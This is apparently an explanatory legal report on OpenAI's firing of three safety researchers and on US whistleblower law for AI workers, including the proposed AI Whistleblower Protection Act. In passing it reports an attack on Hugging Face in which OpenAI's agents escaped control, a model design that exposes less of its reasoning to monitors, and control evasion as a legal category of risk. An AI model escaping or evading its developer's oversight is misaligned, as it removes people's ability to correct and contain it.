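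Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that he told colleagues METR might not get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began to investigate a leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

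OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. One difference, according to the blog thezvi, is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for.

### The reasons each side gives

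The three researchers say that they never leaked confidential information and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Each describes a different reason.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by contacting a third party through "unsanctioned channels". According to The Indian Express, Balesni wrote in a post that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

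Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Financial Express reports her account that the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI's first public statement accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers posted their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI again denied any link to safety concerns and claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not explain what it was. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that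 OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

That last statement does not make clear whether OpenAI dismissed Wang for something she did with the email or for another reason. In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

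The Associated Press reported that Balesni believes OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI has a plausible reason not to answer in detail, because an employer that publishes accusations against former staff risks a lawsuit. But without those details, outsiders cannot check its account.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, however, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

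The agreements still limit what employees can achieve by talking to an assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

### The letter from Congress and the lack of a known lawsuit

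On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about OpenAI's firing of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

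News coverage up to 4 December mentioned no reply from OpenAI to the letter. The company may have replied privately, and it had no legal duty to reply because the letter was not a subpoena. The signatories' party takes control of the House in January 2027, and its committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas.

The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Because the two employees reported a specific failure internally before it caused harm, they might have a stronger claim to protection than someone who contacted an outside evaluator.

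No lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang has been reported, but they may have brought claims out of public view or may still plan to. A complaint to the Labor Department or an inspector general does not appear on a court docket, and arbitration is private. Assuming that OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October 2026, they have until 30 March 2027 to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, and until October 2029 to file a complaint under the contractor statutes or sue under section 1102.5.

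### What they would need to prove under securities law

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the researchers would first have to show that the Act covers OpenAI, which is private. They could argue that OpenAI is an affiliate of Microsoft or a contractor of another public company, but both arguments are uncertain. They would also need to have reported one of the six kinds of violation the Act lists, and their public statements describe concerns about monitoring and outside oversight, not fraud. The most important missing fact is whether any of them told a manager that OpenAI had misled investors or customers, for example about how well it could monitor its models.

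METR's role would be unusually relevant under this Act, because OpenAI had brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak could argue that METR was working for OpenAI with authority to investigate misconduct. OpenAI could answer that METR was independent and studying the behaviour of AI agents, not misconduct by OpenAI's staff. Korbak's argument matters only if the Act covers OpenAI.

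To bring a Dodd-Frank claim, each researcher would have to show that he or she wrote to the SEC before being dismissed. None of the three has publicly claimed to have done so, but the SEC keeps tips confidential, so any of them may have.

Rule 21F-17(a) would not give the researchers a claim, but the SEC could ask whether the phone checks impeded anyone from contacting it. An employer that examines a personal phone may find messages to the SEC or to a whistleblower's lawyer, and employees who expect such a search may avoid contacting the agency. OpenAI could reply that it was looking for the source of a leak to a news site. As in the Hansen case, the answer might depend on whether "impede" refers to a company's purpose or to the effect of its actions. How far the security staff searched and whether the researchers felt free to refuse would also matter.

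### What they would need to prove under other laws

The researchers would not need to allege fraud under the federal contractor statutes, but they would need to show that the statutes cover their employer. The 2025 defence agreement was with an OpenAI subsidiary, and public accounts do not identify which OpenAI company employed the researchers.

They would then have to point to a report made to someone at OpenAI responsible for addressing misconduct, or to one of the listed officials. Reports to METR or Greenblatt would not qualify. A warning that OpenAI's agents could escape again would be specific, because they had already escaped. A warning that future designs might hide a model's reasoning is closer to the warnings of speculative harm that courts have refused to protect.

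California's SB 53 probably fits their work most closely. All three appear to have had jobs assessing or managing the risks it covers, and it defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control. Balesni's conversations with his managers could count as reports to people with authority over him. But he would have to show that he disclosed a specific and substantial danger or a violation of SB 53, rather than just proposing a policy for the industry. All three would also need to show that California law governed their employment.

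Section 1102.5 might protect the researchers if they told a manager that OpenAI was not following its published safety framework. The section applies even if reporting problems was part of an employee's job, which would help safety staff. In their letter, the researchers do not accuse OpenAI of breaking any particular law.

Another California statute, section 980 of the Labor Code, generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal messages. It exempts material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception. Whether it applies would depend on what evidence connected each researcher to the leak before security staff asked for the phones.

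Federal labour law might also protect the three for acting together over their working conditions, unless they were supervisors. They would have six months to file a charge. A petition for slower AI development is mostly about public policy, but a joint demand for clear rules on contact with outside evaluators is much closer to a working condition, since an employee can lose her job for breaking those rules. The three made that demand in their October letter, after OpenAI had fired them, so they would need evidence that they had raised it together before then.

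### Evidence about OpenAI's motive

The researchers would also have to link a protected report to their dismissal. The timing would help them, since Balesni and Korbak had raised concerns only weeks or months earlier. OpenAI would point to the leak, which happened between the concerns and the dismissal and gave it a separate reason to investigate.

The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people. Its investigators questioned some employees it did not dismiss. If any of these had also used Signal with outsiders, the three researchers it fired could argue that their safety work was the reason. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if it had previously fired people for the same conduct when they had raised no safety concerns.

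OpenAI's written rules from September 2026 would also matter. The researchers say the company was still developing its policies on the METR investigation during the work, and that they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI says the policies were clear. The documents that could be used to check these claims are not public. They include any authorisation for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt and the findings of the internal investigation.

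## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many AI workers who report a danger, even if nobody has deceived investors and their company has no federal contract. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa and five other senators introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

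### What a worker could report

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations."

An *AI security vulnerability* is "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" technology is at or beyond the state of the art at the time. A security engineer who finds that a contractor's account can copy the weights of her company's best model could report the flaw without showing that anyone has stolen them. The definition concerns theft of the AI itself, so it would not have covered Attaullah Baig's warnings that WhatsApp engineers could take users' data.

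An *AI violation* can be any violation of a federal law or regulation that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A company can fail in this way without breaking any law. For example, an employee of Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which misrepresented the results of its cyberattack test, could give the real results to a government agency and rely on the bill's protection even if no prosecutor could identify a crime.

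However, the wording creates a timing problem. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect her only if she warns the company again. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. She would have a good argument under the bill if OpenAI already knew of the risk and had not addressed it, but a weaker one if she was the first to notice it. A judge might read the text broadly to protect her, since early warnings are the most useful.

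### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them, whether or not the business is listed on a stock exchange, and sets no threshold for revenue or computing power. Workers do not need a safety-related job to be covered. A finance employee who read about a dangerous model in a board paper would probably fall outside the danger provision in California's SB 53, but this bill could protect her. The bill also covers the use of AI, so it could protect a nurse who reports that her hospital is ignoring a diagnostic system's dangerous errors.

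A worker could report to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor
- someone else at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the misconduct

The last item is broader than its Sarbanes-Oxley counterpart, which requires the colleague to actually have that authority. The bill also omits the word "Federal" before "regulatory or law enforcement agency", so a report to a state agency might count. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend expressly naming state regulators and attorneys general, which would remove the doubt. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might not count, because the Center may not be a regulatory agency.

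### Complaints and remedies

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days.

Under the bill, a worker must file a complaint before she can sue. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law, which sets a 90-day deadline. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but extends the deadline to 180 days, which the bill does not do. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving workers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to the later lawsuit. A worker who relied on the six-year limit could lose her claim 90 days after being fired.

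A similar omission affects the burden of proof. The bill applies the aviation law's contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department, but it lacks the separate sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that also applies the test in court. A company could argue that a worker who moves her case to court has to meet a stricter standard. Congress probably did not intend either result, and a sentence or two could fix both.

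| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of report | Theft risks to leading AI, federal violations involving AI, failure to respond to a serious danger | Six categories of law, mostly fraud | Securities violations |
| Employer | Almost any business that pays the worker | Public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Any employer |
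| Report to a manager only | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Report to Congress only | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| First step | Labor Department | Labor Department | Lawsuit, or arbitration if agreed |
| Deadline for first step | Apparently 90 days | 180 days | Three or six years, up to ten at most |
| Back pay | Double | Single | Double |
| Other damages | Compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy" | Includes emotional distress | Emotional distress not listed |
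| Advance agreement to arbitrate | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Generally enforceable |
| Ban on impeding reports | None | None | SEC Rule 21F-17(a) |
| Award for information | None | None | 10 to 30 percent of money collected |

The bill offers whistleblowers no award. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Congress usually creates awards when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not yet done for AI. An award would also be hard to fund, because the SEC pays whistleblowers from the penalties it collects and this bill creates no penalties. The bill does not require any agency to investigate what a worker reports. An AI employee who reports securities fraud to the SEC could still earn an award under the existing programme.

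### Contracts and equity

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the bill's rights and remedies. This ban expressly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation before a worker seeks relief. The contractor statutes lack that wording, and a court has allowed forced arbitration under one of them.

The ban on waivers would help a worker whose employer sued her for making a protected report. But it would not forbid the company to put a broad nondisclosure clause in her contract, and she might stay silent because she believed the clause. Bullock and Arnold think the ban resolves the problem of broad nondisclosure agreements, while Gitau and colleagues propose a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17(a) that would cover writing or keeping such a clause as well as enforcing it. Gitau and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which, according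 to Sayidali and colleagues, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable.

The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". The word "post-employment" could help a former employee whose company excludes her from a tender offer because she reported a danger, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not clearly cover. But the bill does not mention equity, and its double back pay might include only wages. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options were not wages. They also cite self-reported data showing median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. On those figures, double back pay that counted only salary would roughly equal the total pay lost. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as a form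 of retaliation.

### The skipped test under the bill

If the researcher at the private AI company told only her manager about the skipped cyberattack test and the company fired her, her protection would depend on what else she knew.

If the company had lied to investors about the test, she could report that as a violation of federal law. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would not require her to write to the SEC first, and her company would not have to be public. This would close the gap that *Digital Realty* left for employees of private AI companies, at least when the fraud relates to AI.

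If the company had not deceived anyone, she would have to point to a danger, and the missing test alone would not be enough. If the previous model had nearly failed the same test, she could argue that releasing the new one untested was a failure to respond to a specific danger. She could make the same argument about a danger the company had never mentioned to anyone, which Rule 10b-5 usually does not cover.

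The bill helps her least if she knows only that the company broke its published testing policy. That may violate SB 53, but the bill's definition of an AI violation includes only violations of federal law. She would do better to sue under California law, if it governs her employment. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too, because otherwise a federal statute written for AI workers would protect them less than some states already do.

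### Outsiders, mistakes and disagreements

The bill does not protect a worker who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside safety group. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, the danger is imminent and serious, or the worker reasonably believes that using those channels would be futile. Federal law already protects civil servants who make some disclosures to the press, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling a right to go directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. Congress has rarely given private-sector workers such protection, however.

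People who test models from outside would also have only partial protection. If an evaluation firm fired an employee for telling a regulator about a danger in a developer's model, she could bring a claim against the firm under the bill, because it pays her, but not against the developer if it retaliated by cutting off her access. Unpaid testers and academics have no employer under the bill. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a developer can revoke these testers' access or suspend their accounts after they find something inconvenient.

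The bill would protect a worker whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believed it. This standard is slightly stricter than good faith, which is all that Luskin says is required in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. For example, if a researcher reports that a model can disable a power grid and later tests show that it cannot, she would be protected if the evidence she had at the time reasonably supported her conclusion, but not if she was sincerely alarmed and had little evidence.

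Outcomes are harder to predict when experts disagree about whether something is dangerous. Judges could borrow the test for a "substantial and specific" danger from the cases on civil servants. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms will probably go unprotected, "for better or worse". A researcher who warns that a new design might make future models harder to monitor could therefore lose her case even if she is right.

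Companies and employees will also disagree about what response is "appropriate". In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a similar case under the bill, a company could say it had considered the objection, added some safeguards and reasonably decided to launch.

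### Supporters and critics

The bill's six Senate sponsors are Republicans Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. In a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025), Coons argued that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. The bill would give some people with that knowledge a protected way to share it.

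In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, in support of the bill. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI and the National Employment Law Project. According to Senator Grassley's office, the groups argued that insiders had consistently been among the first to warn about the risks of the technology they build, and that the conduct they disclosed was often "dangerous but not yet illegal".

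Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would place very little burden on companies. It would not delay a product or require a safety test, and a company could comply by not punishing people who report to the right recipients. That is mostly true, although an employer would also have to defend against unfounded claims. Writing in 2025, they had seen no substantial opposition from industry. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Bullock said that at most the bill "doesn't go far enough".

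The most detailed criticism comes from Gitau and colleagues, who want the bill to pass. They object that the bill never defines "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase they say is new to federal whistleblower law. They argue that workers would have to establish two things instead of one, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic response. They overstate the burden slightly, because a worker would need only a reasonable belief about the danger and the response. But they are right that the phrase is likely to cause litigation over the company's judgment, and deleting it would also solve the problem of the first warning. They also want fines for companies that retaliate and protection for workers whose visas depend on their employer.

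A more general worry is that whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a trade-off between protecting workers' disclosures and companies' legitimate interest in secrecy. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They think this bill avoids that danger because it protects only reports made to the government or within the company.

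The bill may leave workers too exposed when they disclose trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for confidential reports of a suspected "violation of law", but failing to respond to a danger may not be illegal. The bill could protect a worker from dismissal for reporting such a failure, but she could still face a trade-secret lawsuit over the documents she sent. Her employer might also argue that sending them was not the "lawful act" that the bill requires.

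The bill would also leave state protections and the securities statutes in place, so a worker who reports investor fraud at a public AI company might have claims under several laws, each with its own deadline. Legal 500 treats this overlap as a useful supplement. Gitau and colleagues worry that the protections will be "fragmented and confusing" if the bill leaves out state-law violations. Bullock and Arnold's hope for a "uniform" system therefore seems optimistic, though the bill would give workers in every state the same minimum protections.

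### Why the bill had not passed by December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the HELP Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. More than a year later, in June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed that referral as the latest action. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Congress was still negotiating that bill in November, and it was unclear whether the amendment would be included.

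In late September Grassley tried unsuccessfully to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before the Senate went into recess, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the committee and the usual debate, but a single senator can stop it. Published accounts do not name an objector or give a reason. Party leaders usually ask their members privately before such a request reaches the floor, so a senator can block a bill without explaining why in public. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking such requests, including one for the Kids Online Safety Act, in the Senate's last week before members left to campaign. At least one obstacle to S. 1792 therefore remained, but the failure is not evidence that many senators oppose it. In April the Senate had passed the bill on contractor whistleblowers without objection.

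S. 1792 will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a 56–44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), four votes short of the 60 usually needed to overcome a filibuster. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the HELP Committee. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI, so the whistleblower provisions could also return as part of a larger bill.

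### The FRONTIER Act and state protections

Other federal proposals, even ones that do not mention whistleblowers, could change what AI workers can report. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with its own whistleblower protections. They later divided most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

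The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists these duties but no protection for employees. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill that could reach the House floor in December.

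Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That list does not include employment law, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive too, though Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

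A state whistleblower law could remain in force but protect fewer reports if Congress displaced the state's AI safety duties. The California researcher's best argument is that skipping the promised test violated SB 53. Without SB 53's safety duties, she would need another violation to report. The FRONTIER Act might supply one, because section 1102.5 also covers reports of federal violations, as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. But skipping the test would violate the FRONTIER Act only if it required companies to carry out their risk plans as well as write them.

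On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary under which more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. A judge would give much more weight to the Act's wording, so this reassurance matters only if Congress writes it into the text.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal AI bill. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is a critic of the draft, says it would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, and would undo most of the California, Illinois and New York laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state powers. Wiblin's account does not mention whistleblower clauses, but the draft could affect employees in the same indirect way, by removing state requirements that they can now report violations of.

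The federal government can also discourage state protections without passing a law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI transparency bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.
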